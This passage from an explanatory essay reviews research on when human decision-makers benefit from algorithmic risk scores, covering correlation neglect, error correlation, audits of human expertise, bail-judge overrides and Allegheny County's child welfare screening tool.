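The left side is the improvement the agency actually gets, taking $L_H$ as the loss when the worker makes the best use of $H$. On the right, $\delta^*$ is the best possible decision with both sources and $\hat\delta$ is the worker's decision, so the last term is the extra loss from combining the sources badly. In the averaging example, the marginal value is 0.125 and the extra loss is about 0.094, which leaves an improvement of 0.031. If the extra loss exceeds the marginal value, the worker would do better without the model.

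A model can't improve the decisions of a worker who ignores it. Wildeman's transcripts cover 207 reports. Teams discussed some of these with a score, and workers changed their decision because of a high score in only two cases.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a hotline team thinks that one child in five with a given kind of allegation is in danger, so the odds are 1 to 4. The team then reads about three earlier investigations of the family, which triple the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of 43 percent. Next, the scoring tool gives the family a high score of 18. If the score is high because of those same three investigations, it adds no information, so the estimate should stay at 43 percent. A team that treats the score as independent evidence will triple the odds again, to 9 to 4, and estimate the probability at 69 percent.

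This error is known as correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues study its effects in a model where the truth is a number and the world contains many equally informative clues about it. The worker has some of the clues and the model has others, so the information overlap can be written as

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{clues that both have}}{\text{clues that the model has}}.$$

Each side's precision, $\tau_H$ for the worker and $\tau_A$ for the model, rises with the number of clues it has, and $\tau_0$ is the precision of what everyone knows beforehand. If the worker mistakenly treats the model's prediction as independent, the expected squared errors are

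$$L_H = \frac{1}{\tau_0+\tau_H}, \qquad L_A = \frac{1}{\tau_0+\tau_A}, \qquad L_{HA} = \frac{1}{T} + \frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2},$$

where $T = \tau_0+\tau_H+\tau_A$. The first part of $L_{HA}$ is the loss if the two sides had no clues in common. The second part is the cost of overlap, which grows because the model tells the worker less that is new and because the worker counts more evidence twice.

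These formulas produce three patterns as the model improves. The boundary between the second and third depends on the worker's precision. The table gives one example of each pattern with $\tau_0$ and $\tau_H$ both set to 1, which puts the boundary at an overlap of 75 percent.

| Overlap | Worker alone is best | Worker with the model is best | Model alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Never | Model's precision up to 2.6 | Above 2.6 |
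| 60% | Up to 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.2 | Above 1.2 |
| 85% | Up to 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When overlap is below 50 percent, even a weak model helps a worker who counts evidence twice. At moderate overlap, a weak model does harm, a better one helps, and a very good one does best without the worker. At high overlap, the worker and model should never work together. But the harm from a weak model is fairly small in these examples, raising the worker's loss by less than 1 percent at 60 percent overlap and by at most about 7 percent at 85 percent overlap.

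The model alone eventually performs best in all three rows only because the worker keeps making the same mistake. A worker who combined the evidence correctly would do at least as well with the model as either would alone. Amin and colleagues therefore suggest training people to recognise shared evidence, and training models to predict what people miss instead of what they already know. An agency could also tell workers which facts a score already includes.

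Where a hotline falls in the table depends on what counts as the worker's information. Colorado's workers could open nearly all the records behind their score, but a clue counts as overlap only if the team has actually taken it in. The true overlap was therefore probably well below 100 percent, though nobody has measured it. The choice of inputs also matters. Allegheny County presumably made its score more accurate when it added the type of allegation to its model, but every screener already had that information.

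Amin and colleagues also treat the worker's information as fixed, but a score can change what workers look for. Grimon and Mills infer from the Colorado teams' notes that having the score drew attention to matters it did not cover, such as family structure and recent changes in the home. They suggest that workers spent less effort finding the history and more interpreting the new allegation in light of it. If so, the tool reduced the overlap between the team's information and the score's by changing how the team used its time.

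### When the worker does not know how good the model is

To combine two sources correctly, a worker has to know how reliable each one is. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) examines when a person can be sure of benefiting from a model if they can easily compare its predictions with their own but have rarely seen how those predictions turned out.

Let $\theta$ be the truth and $h$ the person's estimate of it. The person believes that the covariance between the model's predictions and the truth, a measure of how strongly they rise and fall together, is at least $\delta$. The covariance between the person's errors and the model's errors is at most $\gamma$. When the loss is squared error and the errors follow a bell curve, some way of using the model is guaranteed to help if and only if

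$$\gamma < \delta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(h \mid \theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)}.$$

The fraction is the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is error. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, $\gamma$ is zero or less, and any model with some minimum relation to the truth is good enough. The person starts with their own estimate and compares the model's prediction with the one they would have expected given that estimate. They then adjust their estimate cautiously in the direction of the difference.

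Positively correlated errors make the condition much harder to meet, especially for a skilled person. If $\delta$ is 0.5 and 40 percent of the variation in a worker's estimates is error, $\gamma$ has to be below 0.2. If only 10 percent is error, $\gamma$ has to be below 0.05. Workers and models at a hotline could easily make the same errors, since both may take a long file as a sign of danger when its length partly reflects how often officials visited.

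If the condition fails, the person cannot rule out being worse off, but the model may still be useful. Someone who knew exactly how the model's predictions related to the truth could benefit from any new, relevant information in them.

Byun and Wilder then compared people's errors with those of two language models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. They used one dataset of 7,383 human forecasts of future events and another of forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.96 for the events and 0.22 for the experiments. They also tried several prompts intended to make the models think differently from people. Asking for contrarian reasoning had the largest effect, reducing the correlation to 0.50 for events and −0.34 for experiments. The negative correlation, the only one any prompt produced, let the cautious method reduce the squared error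 of the human forecasts by about 6 percent.

Some of this correlation probably doesn't come from shared reasoning. If a person and a model each give an event a 20 percent chance and it happens, both are 80 points too low, even if they relied on completely different evidence. Surprising events tend to push everyone's errors in the same direction when forecasts are measured against what happened. The study also tested general-purpose language models from 2025 on forecasting questions. A risk score fitted to a county's records might share more or fewer errors with the county's hotline staff.

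### Why well-calibrated predictions are not enough

A prediction is calibrated if events given a 10 percent chance happen 10 percent of the time, and so on for every other probability. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that even when two sources are calibrated, no simple rule for combining them is safe, including averaging them or following the more confident one.

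Their theorem covers any fixed rule that turns two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same source, in some situations it makes more mistakes than the least accurate source. An invented set of 120 families shows how this can happen.

| Worker's estimate | Model's estimate | Families | Children who come to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
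| 10% | 10% | 90 | 0 |
| 10% | 60% | 10 | 10 |
| 60% | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 60% | 60% | 10 | 2 |

Both sides are perfectly calibrated. The worker gives 100 families a 10 percent risk, and a child is harmed in 10 of them. The worker gives the other 20 families a 60 percent risk, and a child is harmed in 12 of them. The same is true of the model. If each side predicts harm whenever its estimate is above 50 percent, each is right about 102 families. Averaging the two estimates gives 35 percent whenever they disagree, so it misses all 20 harmed children in those families and is right about only 92 families overall. Following the more confident side gives the same result.

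The pattern is contrived, and the theorem shows only that calibration alone cannot rule out failure, not that averaging usually fails. Whether averaging works depends on how often each side is right given what the other predicts. Someone with past data on both estimates and the outcomes would notice that, in this population, disagreement indicates danger and two high estimates usually do not. A rule based on those data would be right about 118 families.

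Peng and colleagues identify two conditions that explain why other methods of combining predictions succeed. Either the sources make their errors independently, as in a classic argument for majority voting, or someone learns from past data when to trust each source. An agency cannot assume that its staff and its model make errors independently. It may have data on scores, decisions and outcomes to learn from, but workers don't usually write down a probability, and some outcomes exist only for families the agency investigated.

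The theorem allows one exception. It is always safe to follow a calibrated source that gives a probability of exactly 0 or 100 percent, so an agency could put one side in charge and let the other step in only when certain. Even 95 percent is not enough, because that figure may not hold among the cases where the other side disagrees. The exception is of little use at a hotline, where hardly anyone can be certain whether a child will come to harm. But workers have an advantage over the theorem's rules, which use only the probabilities. A worker who knows that a score is high because of, for example, the record of a relative who has moved away can use that reason to decide how much weight to give the score.

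### Who prevails in a disagreement

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) examines cases where a person and a model give different yes-or-no answers. Suppose the final decision always follows them when they agree. The joint decisions are then more accurate than the model alone if the person is right more often than the model in the disagreements where the final decision follows the person. They are more accurate than the person alone if the model is right more often than the person in the disagreements where the final decision follows the model. Complementary performance, in which the joint decisions outperform both the person and the model, occurs if and only if both conditions hold.

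These conditions follow almost directly from counting correct answers. Each time the person rightly overrules the model, the pair gains a correct answer compared with the model alone, and each time the person wrongly overrules it, the pair loses one. The conditions still help identify what went wrong. Campagner and colleagues applied them to seven datasets in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer, and then made a final decision. The AI was simulated in five of the datasets.

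| Diagnosis | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Doctors rightly kept their answer | Doctors wrongly kept their answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee lesions | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Risk of intestinal bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
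| Spinal fractures | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

In all seven, doctors improved with the AI's help, but they outperformed the AI only in the last three, the ones in which they had been more accurate to begin with. Campagner and colleagues describe the other four as a "dominance trap", in which a strong algorithm discourages people from correcting it.

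The counts suggest a different explanation, which is that doctors lost far more correct answers by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice. In those four datasets, when the doctor was wrong and the AI was right, doctors kept their own answer between 59 and 84 percent of the time. When the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the AI's answer only 9 to 15 percent of the time. A more accurate AI is also right in most disagreements, so a doctor has to choose well when to overrule it.

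### When the shared outcome is the wrong one

Campagner and colleagues needed a correct diagnosis for every patient to count who was right. All the formal results described here grade the person, the model and the two together against one outcome. Ferrario and colleagues list the validity of that outcome among the things complementary performance does not account for. If the outcome is a poor proxy, judgments based on useful human knowledge can look like errors.

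In the earlier example, a child comes to harm only if both the history factor and the present factor are there. Suppose the county has no record of harm and uses foster care placements instead, and that courts place half of the children whose families have the history factor, whatever the present situation, and none of the others. The table shows how accurate the same predictions are for harm and for placement.

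| Prediction | Loss measured against harm | Loss measured against placement |
|---|---|---|
| 25% for every child | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Worker alone, using the present factor | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Model alone, using the history factor | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Worker and model together, using both | 0 | 0.25 |

Together, the worker and the model can identify exactly which children will come to harm. But they predict placements less accurately than the model alone, and less accurately than someone who gives every child the same 25 percent probability. An evaluator who saw only the last column would conclude that the worker was making the model's predictions worse and should stop overriding them. The worker's information has no value for predicting placements in this county, so a statistical test that used placement as the outcome would not detect any information in the overrides that the model lacks.

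Real placements depend partly on present danger, so the distortion in an actual county should be smaller than this, but it will still tend to favour the model fitted to those placements.

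## Testing whether human overrides carry information the model lacks

Suppose the Colorado model gives the girl with the bruise a low score and the team screens her case in anyway. The team may have acted on something the model lacks, such as the bruise. It may have had a goal that the score leaves out, such as keeping the trust of a school that rarely calls. Or it may have made a decision it would not have made on another day. In each case, the county's database would record the same low score and decision to investigate.

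Agreement with a model can be just as hard to interpret. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which they did not. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone against the algorithm's advice may be easier to blame if that person commits a crime. A judge might therefore follow the algorithm despite having good private information that contradicts it.

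### Swapping judgements between matched cases

One way to separate knowledge from noise is to look at cases that are identical as far as the model is concerned. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, turn this idea into a statistical test. Let $J$ be the person's judgement. The null hypothesis is that, among cases with the same $X$, the judgement is unrelated to the outcome:

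$$H_0: \quad Y \perp J \mid X.$$

The analyst pairs cases with identical inputs and tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the two judgements. The analyst then counts the errors across all the pairs and repeats the swapping and counting, say 1,000 times. If the person used only $X$ and some random variation, the two judgements in a pair are interchangeable, and the real data should contain about as many errors as the swapped versions. If the real data contain fewer errors than nearly all the swapped versions, the person must have used something outside $X$. The p-value is roughly the share of swapped versions with fewer errors than the original.

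Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Emergency doctors had to decide whom to admit. The model was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard formula that uses nine facts such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. They counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days.

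| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Patients in need who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors clearly had information that the formula lacked, although a hospital looking only at accuracy might conclude that the formula should decide. In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts, swapping the decisions would have increased errors in 42 pairs and reduced them in 2. In the other 956 pairs, a swap would have changed nothing, because both patients got the same decision or had the same outcome. Without extra information, a split of 42 to 2 would be as unlikely as 42 heads in 44 coin tosses. The doctors could, for example, ask about blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely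 and are not part of the score.

The test can show that doctors use information the model lacks, but it doesn't measure how much that information improves their decisions. Here the improvement was fairly small. Each harmful swap turns two correct decisions into two errors, so random swapping would have reduced the doctors' accuracy on these 2,000 patients by about two percentage points.

The test also assumes that the decision does not affect the outcome. This is doubtful even in the hospital, because a patient who recovered at home counts as correctly discharged even if they would have had an urgent procedure if admitted. Alur and colleagues argue that the problem is limited because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, decides on the procedure, and because the researchers could see whether discharged patients came back.

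This problem would invalidate the test at a hotline if the outcome were foster placement, because children enter foster care only after an investigation. Suppose a team screens reports by tossing a coin. In any matched pair with one child screened in and one screened out, only the first can have a placement on file. Swapping the decisions can then add errors but never remove them, so the test would indicate expertise even though the decisions were random. A county would need an outcome that it can observe either way, such as a hospital visit. It would also have to account for the benefits of investigation, because a team that screened in the children in most danger and protected them all would seem to have picked the safest ones.

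Identical pairs are also rare when a model has several hundred inputs. An agency can instead match cases on the score alone, which Alur and colleagues treat as a special case of their test. This tests whether staff add any information beyond the score. However, staff could pass by reading the records better than the model did, so passing would no longer show that they knew something outside the database.

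### Using judgement only where models cannot separate cases

A hospital that learns its doctors know something extra still has to decide when to listen to them. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, replace identical pairs with larger groups that "look the same" to a whole class of models. A group $S$ qualifies if no model $f$ in the class has more than a weak relationship with the outcome inside it:

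$$|\mathrm{Cov}(f(X), Y \mid S)| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } f.$$

Within each group, the analyst fits a simple regression that predicts the outcome from the human judgement. If people add nothing in that group, the regression gives their judgement a weight of zero. When $J$ and $Y$ lie between 0 and 1, the regression's error satisfies

$$E[(Y-\gamma-\beta J)^2 \mid S] + 4\,\mathrm{Cov}(J,Y \mid S)^2 \le E[(Y-f(X))^2 \mid S] + 2\alpha$$

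for every model in the class. The guaranteed improvement therefore grows with how closely the judgements follow the outcome inside the group.

The researchers tested this on 500 chest X-rays, comparing three radiologists with eight leading models from a public competition to detect a collapsed lung. The majority view of five other radiologists served as the correct answer. Overall, the three radiologists and the models did about equally well. But for 148 patients (29.6 percent), all eight models predicted a collapsed lung. In this group, the three radiologists correctly cleared 43, 48 and 19 percent of the patients who did not have the condition, but missed 16, 27 and 7 percent of those who did.

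Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperformed every model on these patients. They used a measure of correlation, which gives a score of zero to anyone who gives every patient the same answer, as the models did. The radiologists' advantage is less clear when correct answers are counted. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung, so each model was right 106 times, while the radiologists were right 107, 97 and 107 times. But the radiologists gave a finer estimate of risk. When the first radiologist reported a collapse, 79 percent of the patients had one, compared with 49 percent when that radiologist did not. From the models, doctors could learn only the group's average, 72 percent. The finer estimate matters if doctors would treat a patient differently at 49 percent than at 79.

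These radiologists saw only the X-ray, so their advantage came from how they read the image, not from private information, and a better model could eliminate that advantage. And because other radiologists supplied the answers treated as correct, any habit the profession shares would count as accuracy.

In a second experiment, people had richer information than the model. They looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had succeeded. A model that used 33 features of each photograph was right 72.2 percent of the time, while the most accurate set of people was right 67.3 percent of the time. Yet within every set of photographs that the model could not tell apart, people's guesses helped predict success.

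A county could use the method to learn how much weight to give a team's concern about families that no model built on its database can tell apart. It would first need to account for the effects of decisions on outcomes, because this method, too, assumes there are none. The method also assumes that everyone is trying to predict the same outcome.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Researchers can get around missing outcomes in bail cases because courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release far more defendants than others. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used this variation in New York City to compare judges with an algorithm.

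Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss a court date. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 do. Suppose an algorithm then jails the ten it rates riskiest of the lenient judge's 90. If six of those ten had missed court, 12 of the remaining 80 did. With 80 defendants released either way, the algorithm's choice of whom else to jail leads to 12 missed dates and the strict judge's choice to 15. The outcomes for those ten are known because the lenient judge actually released them.

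The comparison is sound, but it is between a strict judge and a lenient judge combined with an algorithm, so it cannot show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even the lenient judge had jailed. Estimating the effect of replacing judges completely requires assumptions about those people. In one such simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law.

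A judge who cared more about violence than about missed hearings could look incompetent on that measure. The researchers therefore checked whether the algorithm achieved its gains by doing worse on other things judges might value. They found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve its gains while also reducing racial disparities in jailing. These results rule out the most obvious alternative goals, but not goals that the court's data do not cover, such as sparing a defendant who is the only carer for a child.

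### Bail judges who override a recommendation

The New York comparison concerned judges' decisions in general, but Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who received an algorithm's advice and could override it. The tool, used in a large mid-Atlantic city, gave each defendant a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. Judges also saw details the tool did not use, including a description of the charges and any concerns a pretrial officer had noted.

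A strict judge will have few released defendants who misbehave, simply because the judge releases so few people. To separate skill from strictness, the researchers compared each judge $j$ with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{\text{alg}}(R_j).$$

Here $R_j$ is the share of defendants the judge releases, $M_j$ is the share of those who miss court or are arrested again, and $M_{\text{alg}}(R_j)$ is what that share would be if the algorithm released the same number of people, starting with those at lowest risk. $\Delta_j$ is zero for a judge who agrees with the algorithm's ranking and departs from its recommendations only because they seem too harsh or too lenient. A negative value means the judge's overrides improved on the ranking.

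In the 2023 working paper by Angelova and colleagues, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10 percent did better. Overrides increased misconduct by an estimated 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

These estimates depend on the near-random assignment of cases to judges. The algorithm would have released some people whom the judges jailed, so the researchers estimated how those people would have behaved. Among defendants below a given risk score, they measured how misconduct changed from stricter to more lenient judges, then extrapolated to the point where everyone below that score goes free. Different extrapolation methods gave similar results. Without extrapolation, the data would have been consistent with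 anywhere from 0 to 98 percent of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

The better and worse judges overrode the tool about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. To find out what distinguished them, the researchers trained a new model to predict the judges' own decisions from the recorded facts. This model copies how judges usually treat those facts but leaves out their private information and their inconsistency. The better judges' actual decisions were better than the ones the model predicted for them, so whatever it left out was helping them, while the worse judges' actual decisions were worse than their predicted ones.

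Some of that inconsistency was a reaction to other cases. After a hearing in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the worse judges became much more likely to jail low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct. They also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. In a survey, the worse judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more on mental health, substance abuse and money. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but the two groups had similar years of experience.

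The better judges also required treatment or counselling more often as a condition of release, and set cash bail less often. Angelova and colleagues interpret the judges' results as skill in predicting misconduct, but treatment may also prevent misconduct. Part of the better judges' advantage could therefore have come from changing what defendants did, in which case an algorithm with the same private information would not match them.

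The other 90 percent could have been pursuing different goals, but the law in this city lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct, which makes the setting unusually suitable for the comparison. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes, and when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. They were also similar within groups defined by race, age, education and severity of the charge. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that if judges had other goals anyway, their overrides would fall short of the legal standard without necessarily being errors of prediction. Arrest is also an imperfect record of offending, so a judge who correctly predicted a crime that the police never solved would still be scored as wrong.

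### Looking for decisions that no threshold can explain

Alur and colleagues refer readers concerned about goals other than accuracy to the economist Ashesh Rambachan's test for systematic prediction mistakes. An analyst can use the test without knowing how a judge weighs jail against misconduct, as long as the analyst has a view about which of a defendant's characteristics may affect that trade-off.

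Call those characteristics $w$, and let $x$ and $x'$ be two values of the remaining recorded facts. A judge who predicts accurately and applies a single risk threshold to everyone with the same $w$ will release people below the threshold and jail people above it. The released must then be no riskier on average than the jailed, even when the two groups differ in other ways:

$$P(Y(1)=1 \mid D=1, w, x) \le P(Y(1)=1 \mid D=0, w, x').$$

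Here $D=1$ means release, and $Y(1)$ is what the defendant does if released.

Suppose a judge decides which young people charged with theft to jail and which to release. Of those released despite several earlier missed hearings, 40 percent miss court again. Of those jailed with no missed hearings, at most 25 percent would have missed court, based on similar defendants whom lenient judges released. If the judge jails people whose risk is above some threshold, that threshold would have to be at least 40 percent to explain the first group and at most 25 percent to explain the second. Private information cannot explain these decisions, because it would still have to place the jailed group above the threshold and the released group below it.

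A different goal could still explain the judge's decisions if it depends on missed hearings. Perhaps the judge thinks that people who miss hearings mostly have chaotic lives and that jail would make things worse. The analyst could then move missed hearings into $w$, and the contradiction would disappear. The more characteristics the analyst allows to affect the judge's goals, the fewer mistakes the test can find.

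### A randomised study of one risk recommendation

Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomised whether a judge saw a risk recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports interim results for 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the cases in the trial. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and nine facts about criminal history to score the risk of missed hearings, new crimes and new violent crimes. A formula then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release without a deposit.

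The following percentages come from counts that Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) gave in an earlier version of the paper.

| | Judge without the recommendation (943 cases) | Judge with the recommendation (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool favoured cash bail | 36% | 35% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25% | 26% |
| Judge and tool agreed | 70% | 76% |

Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it somewhat more often, but hardly changed how often the judge imposed bail.

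To see whether the decisions improved, the researchers had to count two kinds of error. They could directly observe releases without bail that were followed by a new arrest. They could not observe, in any single case, whether someone given bail would have stayed out of trouble without it. Randomisation lets the researchers measure the change in this second error, because both sets of cases should contain the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble without bail. Each of those people either got bail or did not, so if the recommendation raises the share who go free without bail and stay out of trouble from 55 to 56 percent, it must have reduced unnecessary bail by one percentage point.

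The study found no significant change in either type of error, and the judge did not get better at choosing when to depart from the tool. The best rule the researchers found was to show the recommendation only in cases with several high scores, which would have reduced errors by just about one percentage point.

The tool alone appeared to do worse than the judge, mainly because it would have imposed more unnecessary bail. Since no case was left to the tool, the researchers could calculate only a range for the difference. They found the judge clearly preferable if one unnecessary bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a new arrest. At lower ratios, neither was clearly preferable.

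This result need not contradict the finding that an algorithm beat 90 percent of judges, because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they compared only how well the algorithm and the judges ranked defendants. In Dane County, the tool used its own threshold and recommended bail in over a third of cases, while the judge imposed it in a quarter. At that threshold, a tool that ranked defendants as well as the judge would still have produced more unnecessary bail. The Dane County result is therefore good evidence against following the tool's recommendations as written, but much weaker evidence that the judge had information the scores left out.

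### Sentencing, where judges have several lawful goals

Angelova and colleagues warn against applying their method to sentencing, where the law lets judges pursue several aims at once. They cite a study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac of Virginia judges who received risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. The scores led judges to give longer sentences to high-risk defendants and shorter ones to low-risk defendants, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, whom the tool rated as high-risk largely because of their age.

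Many judges regard youth as a reason for leniency because they think young people are less to blame for what they do. Suppose a 20-year-old has a 50 percent chance of re-arrest and a 45-year-old convicted of the same offence has a 30 percent chance. A judge who knows both figures may still give the older defendant the longer sentence. An evaluation based on re-arrest would count this, and every other case in which the judge spared a young defendant, as a failure to recognise risk. Comparing judges only on defendants of the same age would remove this confusion, because a shared leniency towards youth could no longer affect the ranking. Mercy shown for any other reason, such as remorse or a sick parent at home, would still look like a mistake.

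## How hotline workers in Allegheny County used a screening score

Allegheny County has used its screening score for ten years and has let researchers study its records and its staff at work. A software fault also created an accidental experiment, in which hotline workers saw scores that were sometimes wrong for more than a year.

### The tool and its changes since 2016

The county asked for proposals in 2014 and chose a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services later estimated that staff without a score had investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones. "Risk" here means the chance that a child will be placed in foster care, so some of those decisions may have been sound.

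The Allegheny Family Screening Tool went live in August 2016. Its first version used demographic data and records of child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health for everyone named in a report. It produced one score for the risk of foster care placement and one for the chance of another report, but staff saw only the higher of the two. A score of 16 could therefore mean a high risk of placement or only a high chance of another report.

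In November 2018 the county switched to a version that predicted only foster care. This version dropped some of the data on public benefits and added birth records.

From the start, a foster care score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory screen-in", which a supervisor could override by documenting the reasons. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, report that this label applied to 29.3 percent of the children whose reports staff could choose to screen in or out. Supervisors still screened out 21 percent of those children, so the rule worked as a default. In 2018 the county added a default for low scores. It initially covered only 4 percent of reports, according to Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, and the county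 widened it a year later.

In October 2026, the county still described the tool on its website as in use, and wrote that the score estimates how likely a child is to experience harm within two years. The model predicts removal from home, so the county was describing a proxy for harm as if it were harm.

### When the software displayed the wrong scores

The fault was in the database queries that supplied the live model. Some wrongly returned zero, so a family with several past reports could be scored as if it had none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, compared the score that workers saw with a corrected score calculated afterwards. The study covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those that the law required the county to investigate and those about families already under investigation.

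Workers responded to the tool by changing which reports they screened in. They screened in about 45 percent of reports both before and after its introduction, but the share rose from 58 to 71 percent among those with a corrected foster care score of 18 or more.

Suppose two families both have a displayed score of 12. For one family, 12 is correct. The other should have a 17, but the software has lost part of that family's history. The figures for displayed scores of 11 to 15 show that hotline workers treated such families very differently, although workers who relied only on the display would have investigated them equally often.

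| Displayed score | Reports screened in | Investigated reports that led to services |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

Workers also resisted some scores that were too high. They screened in 66 percent of all reports labelled mandatory, but only 57 percent of those labelled that way by mistake. Below the top of the scale, they were much less likely to correct a score that was too high than one that was too low.

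Workers could have produced these results without noticing an error. The fault erased records, so a family whose score was too low usually had a longer file than the score reflected, and workers could still open that file. Someone who ignored the score and read the file would have produced the same pattern. The rise from 58 to 71 percent suggests that workers gave the score some weight, so they were probably using both the score and the file.

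The study is therefore good evidence that workers can recover $X$, the recorded information, when software loses it. It is much weaker evidence that they add $Z$, because a "correct" score here is the one the model would have given with the right records. The figures on services don't settle this either, because although investigators never saw the score, they also had access to the family's history.

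Most displayed scores were equal or very close to the corrected ones. The workers had also learned to screen reports before the county introduced a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that staff who start with one might be less practised at reading the raw records. They also point out that the tool showed no reasons for its scores. A list of the facts behind each score might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded workers they didn't need to check the database.

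### Weighing the score against the call

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours at the hotline observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors to see how they made these decisions. They saw screeners make only 7 recommendations with the tool and supervisors make only 14 decisions, so their study is better evidence of how workers reason than of how often they are right.

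Workers used details of the allegation to build an account of what was happening in the home and why, which helped them decide whether to rely on the score or overrule it. Cheng and colleagues, who drew on the same visits, describe a report about a mother of four who was allegedly using drugs. The score was 11, which the screener considered low. But some of the children were young, one had recently missed school, and there were serious concerns about their teeth. The screener recommended an investigation because of the combination of problems, and would have closed the report if it had contained only one or two of them.

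In another case the score was 20, the highest possible, and the screener wanted to close the report. The family had many earlier reports and had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times. But the child was already in custody, so the screener saw no use in investigating them. The prediction could have been accurate and still irrelevant to the decision.

Workers also saw a more general mismatch between the score and their work. They distinguish safety (whether a child is in danger now) from risk (what may happen later). One screener said that a dirty home was a risk but not an impending danger. The score predicts risk, in the form of foster care within two years, while the hotline's most pressing duty is to find out whether a child is safe now. But a worker who disregards a high score because nothing looks urgent today may be repeating the mistake that the county found in its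 reviews of critical incidents.

The county trained staff to use the tool, but they did not know which facts it used or how it weighted them. Some reran it with slightly altered information to see how the score changed. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes this guesswork as a collaborative "game". One screener asked a visiting researcher to explain the system.

Some of the workers' guesses were wrong. One said the tool ignored the allegation, however shocking, but the 2019 model did use the type of allegation. A worker with this belief could easily count the allegation twice. Some workers also felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing with it required.

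### Racial gaps with and without the score

Critics had warned that a county short of money might one day rely on the tool alone to make decisions. County leaders said they never used it that way. Cheng and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the county had screened in every child with a score of 15 or more, the range the tool labelled high risk. They used corrected scores for about 47,700 records from August 2016 to May 2018. Each record represented one child named on one report.

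| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| Score alone | 71% | 51% | 20 |

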